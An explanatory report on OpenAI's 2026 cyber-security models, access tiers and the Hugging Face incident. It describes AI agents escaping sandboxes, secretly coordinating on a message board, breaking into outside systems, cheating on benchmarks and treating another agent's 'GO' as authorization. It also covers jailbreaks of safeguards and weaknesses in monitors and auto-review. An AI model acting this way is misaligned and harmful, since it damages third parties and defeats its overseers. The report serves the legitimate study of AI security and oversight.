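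OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check the result because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration error. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak its other outside testers had found and verified. This is reassuring about known jailbreaks, but an attacker would look for a new one.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) contrasted the two companies in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noting that OpenAI's model was generally available. Willison (2026) made the same point on the day of the evaluation. But AISI had tested GPT-5.5's skill partly with a version that refused fewer requests. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI stressed that its results did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could obtain.

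The Decoder took the results as a hint that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview more widely. But the models' equal skill is just as consistent with OpenAI having released GPT-5.5 too widely, and the six-hour jailbreak is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

AISI also considered cyber skill to be a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and programming. If so, a developer cannot confine the skill to a specialized model and must also add safeguards to each new general model or restrict who can use it.

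### Daybreak at its launch

OpenAI announced Daybreak on 11 May, four days after the three-level scheme. Daybreak combined the existing access levels with OpenAI's Codex Security tool and a group of partner companies, but included no new model. OpenAI sold it to organizations that wanted to find and fix flaws in their software. OpenAI still used TAC to decide who could use the less restricted models, and later called TAC Daybreak's "governance model".

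Codex Security, which OpenAI had previewed in March, begins by reading a customer's code and building a threat model, a description of what an attacker might want and how they could get it, which the customer can edit. The tool then looks for realistic ways to attack the software, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes repairs for a person to review. It also returns evidence of its tests so the customer can document the flaws and their fixes. OpenAI claimed the process could reduce hours of analysis to minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*.

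The eight launch partners were Akamai, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Oracle, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026) reported that all eight were building Daybreak's capabilities into their products or services through TAC. OpenAI had said in its 7 May post that it works with such companies because network companies can block likely attacks while a software maker is still preparing a fix for a flaw, and monitoring companies can detect whether anyone is already exploiting it.

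The Daybreak website gave other organizations two options, "Request a vulnerability scan" and "Contact sales". Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* found no price list. Standard GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, but OpenAI had not published a price for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Futurum Group's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims For The Agentic AppSec Workflow* observed that customers submitted code for individual scans, although OpenAI presented Daybreak as part of everyday software development.

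Requesting a scan was also separate from getting access to a less restricted model. Individuals and organizations applied for TAC through separate forms, and OpenAI reviewed each request. Neither TAC approval nor a signed contract automatically gave access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

### Comparisons with Project Glasswing

Reporters presented Daybreak as OpenAI's answer to Project Glasswing but disagreed on how open it was. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* described Daybreak as publicly available and Glasswing as a walled garden, while The Next Web called access to Daybreak "tightly controlled". As in April, the two outlets were describing different parts of the program. Any organization could request a scan, but OpenAI still chose who received the permissive models.

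The difference from Glasswing was clearest at the lowest access level, where OpenAI offered everyone a model about as skilled as Mythos Preview and relied on filters to block dangerous help. An ordinary company could start checking its own code without joining a program. But OpenAI accepted the risk that an attacker would get past the filters, a risk Anthropic had largely avoided by keeping its model private.

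Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks belonged to both programs. Large security companies had little reason to choose only one, since each model might find flaws that the other missed. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this in ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks, but each also solved dozens that the other did not. The overlap in membership gave some of the organizations best able to defend themselves access to two restricted models, while many smaller ones had neither.

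Some observers saw commercial motives in both programs. Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research company Forrester, recommended trying the new tools but noted that AI companies need customers to buy subscriptions and use tokens. According to Gizmodo's *Daybreak OpenAI's answer to Anthropic's Project Glasswing has arrived*, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program cURL, had called Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview an "amazingly successful marketing stunt". In June, cURL was among the first projects to join OpenAI's new program for open-source software.

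### The full GPT-5.5-Cyber

On 22 June OpenAI expanded Daybreak and replaced the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber with a full version. The full version was more capable than GPT-5.5 as well as more permissive, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). OpenAI reported results on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws | 81.8% | 85.6% |
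| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in complex software and demonstrate them | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 25.95% | 39.5% |

GPT-5.5-Cyber scored modestly higher than GPT-5.5 on CyberGym. The gain was largest on ExploitGym, where its score was about 50% higher. OpenAI described the model as its strongest for finding flaws and helping to repair them, but it improved most at the skill most useful to an attacker. That gave OpenAI a stronger reason than in May to restrict the model. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the scores came from OpenAI's own tests.

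ExploitGym's 898 tasks come from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must develop an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges.

The agent proves success by retrieving a secret value that it could not otherwise reach. AI judges then check that it used the intended flaw, because agents often retrieved the secret in other ways. GPT-5.5 retrieved it in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120 of them.

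Those 120 successes amount to about 13%, half of the 25.95% that OpenAI reported for the same model in June. Wang and colleagues stopped each attempt after two hours, and GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks. OpenAI did not publish a time limit with its scores, so the two results are not comparable. The difference between OpenAI's own scores for its two models is more informative.

The scores also don't measure how often a model could break into a well-protected system, because Wang and colleagues obtained their main results with standard security protections turned off. When they turned the protections on and repeated the tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved, its successes fell from 120 to 21.

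OpenAI continued to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber only to a limited group of verified defenders, with added monitoring and review. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped test the model before its release. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the launch drew far less political resistance than Anthropic had met with its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and found no clear reason for the difference. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored slightly higher on CyberGym than Mythos 5, which scored 83.8%.

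### From finding flaws to repairing them

The rest of the June expansion addressed the complaint practitioners made in April that repairs were difficult. OpenAI now agreed that repair had become the bottleneck.

OpenAI released a new version of the plugin that brings Codex Security into Codex, its programming assistant. Developers could scan a whole codebase or only a recent change. They could also import reports from other scanners or outside researchers, and have the plugin check them and draft repairs. People still decided which repairs to apply.

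OpenAI said that Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and an automated process had judged more than 500,000 fixed. The human-reviewed count is stronger evidence because a person confirmed each repair. Neither count measures how serious the flaws were or how many others remained open.

The Daybreak Cyber Partner Program let security companies use GPT-5.5 with TAC in the products and services they sold. More than two dozen companies took part at the start, including CrowdStrike, IBM, Okta and Sophos. Their customers could benefit from the model's work but had no direct access to it. Normally, TAC members could not use their access for outside customers.

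The program could help small organizations that had no security staff and would never apply to OpenAI. It also gave the partners part of the responsibility for preventing misuse, because they would know their customers better than OpenAI did. OpenAI had worried about this kind of indirect access in April, and it promised to work with the partners on monitoring and standards for preventing abuse.

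For open-source software, OpenAI founded Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits, in collaboration with HackerOne and Calif. Many important open-source projects depend on a few people. OpenAI cited research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. AI tools can make these developers' work harder by sending them thousands of reports, many of them wrong.

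Patch the Planet therefore paid experts to do the sorting. The experts first asked a project's maintainers what help they wanted and how they wanted to receive reports. They then used OpenAI's models to look for flaws, removed false and duplicate findings, and prepared fixes. Maintainers decided which fixes to accept. Participating projects also received ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, credits for OpenAI's API and conditional access to Codex Security.

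More than 30 projects had joined by 22 June, including cURL, Python and Go. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the engineers worked on 19 projects in the first week. They filed 51 issues, 19 of which had been fixed by the time Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* appeared. OpenAI said that maintainers had accepted dozens of patches and that hundreds of other possible problems still needed review.

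OpenAI had also begun extending TAC to governments, as it had promised in April. Within a month it had set up partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions, including the cybersecurity agency ENISA. OpenAI planned to work with critical infrastructure operators to identify the systems they were responsible for, so that its safeguards could depend on the target of a request as well as the person making it.

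## July and early August 2026: the Hugging Face incident and the Astra pause

OpenAI released its next general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July 2026, along with two smaller models, Terra and Luna. At the US government's request, it had first offered a preview to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were, OpenAI said at the time.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its safeguards

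OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models High for cybersecurity. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Sol never finished a similar simulation that had antivirus software on every machine, though it came within two steps of the end three times. Irregular judged Sol about equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger.

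OpenAI tested whether Sol had reached Critical by having it search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol worked on this for days and found credible flaws but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI thought Sol's main weakness was judging which leads to pursue further.

OpenAI gave Sol stronger system-level safeguards than any earlier model. The main addition was activation classifiers, which look for patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. If the patterns suggest harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI also kept its two-stage monitoring of conversations. It said Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The safeguards also obstructed some harmless users, who could retry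 a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Daybreak Blue later removed these safeguards for approved defenders.

The evidence on how well the safeguards resisted attack was mixed. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips searching for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found let an attacker solve 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws, and none after OpenAI made repairs. But AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing, often within hours, and expected to find more. A real attacker would probably need longer because, unlike AISI, they could not see how the safeguards classified each attempt.

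In the system card, OpenAI also warned that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though it rarely did so. METR, an independent evaluator, caught Sol cheating so often that it did not consider its measurement of the model's abilities reliable. In one impossible AISI task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. When OpenAI published the card, agents in one of its own tests had already escaped their restrictions.

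### How the agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could develop exploits. To see their full abilities, it used versions that refused fewer cyber requests and turned off the filters that protect its public products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without direct internet access. But the agents could install software through an internal OpenAI service that was connected to the internet.

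The problem had begun in May, during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving messages for one another in the software service and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had restored their message board and their internet access.

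Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Many were stuck on their tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. The agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. From 10 July they used exposed login credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems, where they eventually ran code on dozens of servers. GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part, reproducing one of the exploits and copying some private test data into a public dataset.

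The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the secret value by cheating. Some kept looking for genuine solutions because they had read that ExploitGym also checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, although OpenAI's internal version of the test did not include that check.

Some agents stopped taking part when they saw what the others were doing. Another agent paused, noting that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized. It continued after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as permission.

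GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, as OpenAI stated when it launched that model in August. OpenAI did build it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was.

The incident also suggests that testing agents alone can miss what they can do together. The agents had pooled their discoveries and computing time, which OpenAI said made them far more capable than any one agent. OpenAI's tests had led it to conclude that Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. The break-in does not contradict that conclusion, because a different model carried out most of it and Hugging Face was not necessarily as well defended as the targets in OpenAI's definition.

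### Detection and damage

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It suspected the attacker was using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI received a security alert about its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had caused the breach. Fortune (2026) called the breach "the first significant autonomous AI hack" and reported that OpenAI was under heavy pressure to explain itself. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August.

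The agents had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials for Hugging Face's services, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets on its site, or the software it distributes. In a longer report, discussed by Willison (2026), Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was a set of benchmark solutions in five datasets. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

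Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to the police. OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It also told the maker of the software service about the flaws its agents had found.

Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, a problem that vetted access is meant to solve. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face did not name the providers and said it was not arguing against safeguards. It advised other defenders to have a suitable model ready before an emergency.

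OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to TAC, but the attack was already over. A defender who first applies for access during an attack may get it too late to be useful, so the program works best for organizations that expect to need it.

### Authorized users and unauthorized actions

In the Hugging Face incident, the "users" were OpenAI's own researchers, who were running a legitimate test. TAC's identity check would have approved them.

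OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that the same thing had happened to two of its outside testers. AISI had told its agents which simulated networks to attack, turned off the cyber filters and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It later found 19 cases in which agents had gone beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another developer's models. In one, Sol used an access token that another agent had left exposed and opened accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet, though AISI found no evidence that any real system had contacted it. AISI had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet and thought this might have contributed.

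Irregular's test went wrong for simpler reasons. Irregular told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The target's made-up name happened to match a real website, and the model broke into that site, apparently misidentifying it as part of the exercise.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

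OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, names two ways a model with advanced cyber skills could cause severe harm. A malicious person could use it, or the model could take unauthorized actions even if its users meant no harm. Vetting users reduces the first risk but does little about the second, which can increase when OpenAI removes safeguards for approved users. The August announcement of the Daybreak tiers acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from "misuse or misalignment".

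After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure the second risk. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems, giving agents a chance to cheat instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests. Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release next, did not do so in any test. The tasks were extremely difficult and OpenAI had told the models to develop exploits, so these figures are not estimates of how often Sol would misbehave for a customer.

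In a separate test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An approved defender who uses Sol through OpenAI's own products is therefore safer than the researchers were in July, but one who builds an agent through the API would have to add similar limits.

Directly restraining an agent requires technical limits, which OpenAI's contracts with approved organizations cannot replace. These limits include an isolated environment, a list of permitted targets and a review of risky actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI recommended all three to customers when it introduced the August tiers.

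### The pause on Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Its internal tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in programming and cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI did not give Astra a Critical rating until 1 September, after more testing, but some reports made the earlier finding sound more definite. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that OpenAI had assessed Astra's capabilities as "critical", though it also quoted the more cautious wording. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) described the announcement correctly.

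OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, the files someone would need to copy it. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and planned to have government agencies and safety organizations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would go more slowly until the right safeguards were in place. Sam Altman still intended to make Astra generally available and hoped the delay would be short.

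Constantin suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had slowed down because of what its own model could do. Security practitioners mostly welcomed the decision, but two whom Muncaster quoted had doubts. Nick Mo, chief executive of Ridge Security Technology, said that criminals already had open-weight models with similar abilities, so limits on legitimate customers only made defense harder. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, said AI companies had warned everyone else about the need for safeguards without adopting them themselves, and he wanted outside oversight. The July incident supports Strand's criticism, since OpenAI had not applied its existing monitoring to the tests in question.

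### New controls on OpenAI's research

On 18 August, OpenAI explained how the Hugging Face incident and the early findings about Astra had changed its research. It had paused several kinds of work, which resumed at different times.

| Work that OpenAI paused | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI soon restored a more limited form of code execution, then reviewed each type of work separately |
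| Reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on rewards, for the latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | As each type of work met them; much was still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |

OpenAI redesigned its research systems so that a break-in at one point would not by itself give an agent access to the internet or other internal networks. It also expanded its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. It monitored all of Astra's other tool use as well.

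The monitoring starts with classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated systems, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

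OpenAI later calculated that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognizing that kind of behavior, and the next incident could involve different behavior.

OpenAI also began rewarding models in training for recognizing that a task is broken or impossible and stopping safely, which the agents in July had rarely done. It created exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from anyone without the authority to give them, including other agents.

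## 10 August 2026: how the Blue and Red tiers work

On 10 August, three days after announcing the pause on Astra, OpenAI reorganized vetted access to its models into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

### What each tier provides

A security request to GPT-5.6 Sol can fail because a filter blocks it or because the model itself refuses. The Blue tier deals with the filters. OpenAI recommended that most defenders start with Blue for work such as finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to incidents and checking fixes. Hugging Face's staff had needed roughly this kind of access in July.

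Blue members use the same Sol model as the public, with the refusals it learned in training. Sol may still decline to help with a penetration test of a production system, meaning one that a business relies on daily. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, Blue made almost no difference to how often Sol complied.

Red deals with the trained refusals by providing specialized models. OpenAI trained Sol further to make the newest one, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was meant to refuse fewer high-risk dual-use requests and perform better at some specialized tasks, such as finding zero-days. OpenAI intended Red for teams whose authorized work includes advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red teaming. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that customers could not use GPT-5.6-Cyber to find weak points in production systems. The article reversed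 OpenAI's explanation that it trained the new model because Sol refused work such as testing production systems.

OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-5.6 Cyber*, lists the specialized model at $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber can handle 400,000 tokens at once. Sol can handle about 1.05 million under Blue, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue*, so Sol is better suited to reading a large codebase in one go. Customers of either tier can send between 500 and 15,000 requests a minute, depending on how much they already use OpenAI's API.

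### What was new and what was renamed

The August tiers correspond closely to the three access levels that OpenAI had introduced in May.

| Level in May | Level from 10 August | Main model in August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 by default | Standard access | GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer model, same kind of access |
| GPT-5.5 with TAC | Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | New name and newer model |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | New name, new specialized model and separate approval |

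TAC became Daybreak Access. In the August announcement, OpenAI labeled GPT-5.5-Cyber a Red model, although the model was older than the tier. But customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber did not automatically join Red. On a help page from about 20 August, OpenAI called their access "legacy" and told them that Red required separate approval.

OpenAI also stopped tying the name of each access level to one model. Developers could now request a model through an alias, a fixed name for the tier that OpenAI can later point to a newer model. Customers do not have to rewrite their software when OpenAI switches models, and their approval can extend to a model that did not exist when OpenAI vetted them. OpenAI made an exception in November, when it required Red customers to get another approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

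### Which restrictions remain in Blue

In its announcement, OpenAI first promised that Blue would have safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work", then wrote that Blue "removes those guardrails", referring to the system-level safeguards around Sol. Reporters understood this differently. SiliconANGLE wrote that Daybreak removed many of the filters, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that Blue members would get Sol with "system-level safeguards".

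OpenAI's documentation supports "tailored" better than "removes". On its August help page, OpenAI warned approved customers that they could still encounter system-level blocks and model refusals. A filter might stop a request, slow it down or send it to another model if the request looked offensive, unusually risky or too ambiguous. By November, OpenAI was telling Blue customers that "most existing safeguards and usage policies continue to apply".

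The May rules are the best indication of what the remaining filters block. Even for TAC members, OpenAI continued to block credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for hiding in a system or keeping access to it. Since Blue is largely the same level under a new name, these limits probably carried over.

If a filter blocks clearly defensive work, the cause may be a mistake or a wrong setting, and OpenAI asks customers to report it. If Sol itself refuses the request, changing the settings will not help, and the customer may need to apply for Red.

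OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy also applies to both tiers. It forbids compromising a system without permission or going beyond the permission given, even with techniques that would be legitimate in an authorized test. Members may not resell their access or use it to power a service for outside customers.

### How an individual gets access

At launch, OpenAI said both tiers were available to approved individuals and organizations. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although OpenAI said some might have Red as an exception. Applicants for Blue had to be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. OpenAI did not offer the program in every region.

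Under the November procedure, applicants had to secure their accounts before verifying their identity. They registered at least two secure sign-in methods, one of them a physical security key, and saved a set of recovery keys. OpenAI then signed them out of all their devices and disabled passwords and the login codes it sends by email or text message. Applicants then completed the identity check, chose which physical key to use for Daybreak, and checked their account page for a decision.

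Persona examines the applicant's government ID, and OpenAI considers other signals, such as the security of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Passing the check does not guarantee approval, because OpenAI also assesses the risk and the applicant's intended work.

In August, OpenAI did not let rejected applicants retry or appeal, and its support staff could neither overturn nor explain a decision. By November, some applicants could try again, but support staff still could not change the result. Keeping the reasons secret makes it harder for impostors to learn how to pass, but it also prevents genuine researchers from finding out why they were rejected.

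By about 20 August, OpenAI had discovered a technical fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the affected individuals. It apologized and invited them to reply or reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. On its help page, OpenAI did not explain the fault or state how many accounts it affected. The removals suggest that OpenAI had admitted people without properly completing a check it considered necessary. In February, it had listed identity verification errors among the ways its vetting could fail.

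### How an organization gets access

Organizations applied through a form, where they identified themselves and described the security work they planned to do. In early August the form still used the program's old name. OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Romanian version with its main legal terms in English, required the signer to attest that they had authority to sign and had made reasonable inquiries to confirm the answers. The signer also had to promise to tell OpenAI if any answer stopped being true.

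The terms allowed a customer to give access only to members of its own staff who needed it. The customer had to tell OpenAI immediately if it suspected misuse or a stolen login. OpenAI could ask for more evidence, impose new conditions or suspend access without a refund whenever it thought this necessary.

Government users accepted extra limits. They could use their access only for defensive work that supported an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that a government had validated. Contractors could not use this access for their other business. OpenAI excluded offensive operations, even if a government had the authority to attack an adversary's systems.

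OpenAI's checks on organizations changed during the autumn. In November, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona contacted each new applicant for a "Know Your Business" check, the equivalent of an identity check for companies. OpenAI then reviewed whether the organization was suitable and told it whether it qualified for Blue, Red or both. By early December, companies could apply for Blue inside OpenAI's products, and OpenAI required the business check only "if requested". Companies that wanted Red had to go through their OpenAI account representative.

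The first version gave OpenAI the same outside check on every new company. The second may be faster for companies OpenAI already knows, but it relies more on OpenAI's judgment about when to investigate.

Under the August rules, approval changed how the models behaved only after one of the customer's administrators enabled Daybreak for a particular project and then enabled the approved model. A project is a section of a customer's API account with its own keys, the credentials that software uses to connect. The administrator also had to create or refresh a key before testing the new access.

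In June, OpenAI had required customers to reserve an entire organization account or workspace for internal security work. The new controls allowed a company to run a public chatbot and a security project under one organization account and relax the safeguards only for the security project. If the safeguards had been relaxed for the whole account, members of the public using the chatbot might also have gained access to capabilities approved only for the company's security work.

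By November, OpenAI had made the controls more precise. Administrators could not enable Daybreak in an account's default project. For Codex, they could grant access to selected roles, and each approved user had to turn on a switch in the app before making a request. Approved users could leave the switch off for ordinary programming and keep the standard safeguards. OpenAI also required organizations with Red to enforce single sign-on, which makes employees log in through their employer's system.

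After these checks, OpenAI's automated systems continue to look for suspicious activity by customers who use its High- and Critical-rated cyber models through the API. If they detect enough of it, OpenAI may limit access to the model while it reviews the activity. OpenAI acknowledged in its developer guide that it was still adjusting these systems and that they would sometimes flag legitimate work, so a security team could lose access in the middle of an authorized test.

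### Protecting accounts

In July, before it introduced the new tiers, OpenAI announced that individual members would have to use physical security keys from 1 September. The rule was meant to stop thieves from taking over approved accounts.

A qualifying key stores a secret credential that the user cannot copy to another device. Since June, individual members with the most permissive access had been able to meet the rules with a passkey saved on a phone or computer, or in a password manager that syncs it across devices. An attacker who takes over the syncing service may be able to get the passkey.

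According to the FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, members without a qualifying key would keep ChatGPT but return to standard access. The key maker Yubico (2026) announced on 1 September that the requirement had taken effect. By November, however, OpenAI's help pages listed a deadline of 1 October for existing individual members.

To enforce the rule, OpenAI requested signed information about each key's model and rejected two models made by TrustKey. Members who lost their keys could use a recovery key but had to wait 48 hours. Support staff could not bypass this process. If they could, a thief might persuade them to reset an account. A member who lost every sign-in method and recovery key might lose the account permanently. The rule cannot stop malware on a computer where the member is already logged in.

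### Restraining agents

The Hugging Face incident had shown that an agent could cause harm even when the person running it had permission to do the test. OpenAI's other August measures were meant to limit what an approved member's agents could do.

Codex normally runs in a sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the sandbox determines where the agent can write files, whether it can use the network and which locations remain protected. When the agent needs to go outside these limits, it asks for approval. People who run long tasks may not want to keep answering these requests, so some switch to full-access mode, which removes the restrictions.

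That mode had already led to accidents in ordinary programming. In July, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. He found that this happened most often in full-access mode without a sandbox or automatic review (comment reproduced in Willison, 2026). The model had mistakenly deleted the user's home directory while trying to set up a temporary directory.

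OpenAI "strongly" encouraged Daybreak customers to use auto-review instead. In this mode, a second agent decides whether the first may act outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads a shortened record of the conversation, the relevant tool activity and the exact action that needs approval, but does not see the first agent's private reasoning. It should reject attempts to search for passwords, send secrets to an untrusted destination, seriously weaken security or destroy data.

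After a rejection, Codex tells the first agent to find a safer approach or stop and ask the user, and not to attempt the same action another way. It ends the agent's turn after three rejections in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a rejected action, but the reviewer can still refuse it. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* that OpenAI introduced safer auto-review defaults for cyber-capable models in a Codex update on 5 August.

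Auto-review examines only actions that require approval, so it doesn't check anything an agent's sandbox already permits. The agents in the Hugging Face incident reached the internet through flaws in a software service they had permission to use, so a reviewer that examined only requests to leave the sandbox might have missed the escape. OpenAI also warned that the reviewer could make mistakes and should not replace a well-designed sandbox.

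For this reason, OpenAI advised customers to keep security agents away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to test the sandbox regularly for ways out. A Blue customer checking a copy of its own code can usually follow this advice. A Red customer may have hired a penetration tester to examine a live system. In that case it cannot isolate the agent from its target, and depends more on limiting which systems the agent can reach.

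OpenAI told customers to specify the systems and actions they had authorized. Customers could enforce some of these limits through permission profiles, which are sets of technical rules for Codex. OpenAI's *Permissions*, for example, describes a read-only profile that lets the agent inspect a project without changing it. Without such enforcement, a written scope depends on the agent correctly identifying its target, which the model in Irregular's test had failed to do.

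OpenAI recommended most of these measures but did not require them. In August, its rules about who could log in were firmer than its rules about how customers contained their agents. Individuals had to use a security key but did not have to turn on auto-review, and organizations could make the reviewer's policy stricter or more lenient.

### The expanded partner program

OpenAI expanded its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program on the same day. Partners, who had started in June with GPT-5.5 under TAC, could now apply for Blue or Red, depending on the work.

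The companies named in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) include large consultancies and service companies such as Accenture, Capgemini, EY, IBM, KPMG and PwC. They also include the security testing specialists NCC Group and SpecterOps, and technology companies such as Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Many of the technology companies had worked with OpenAI since Daybreak's launch in May.

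Partners could add a limited model-based function to a product customers already used, and show them selected results there. Or their own trained staff could operate the model during a security service and give the customer the findings. OpenAI reviewed each company's proposal, and its engineers helped partners build and test the safeguards before launch.

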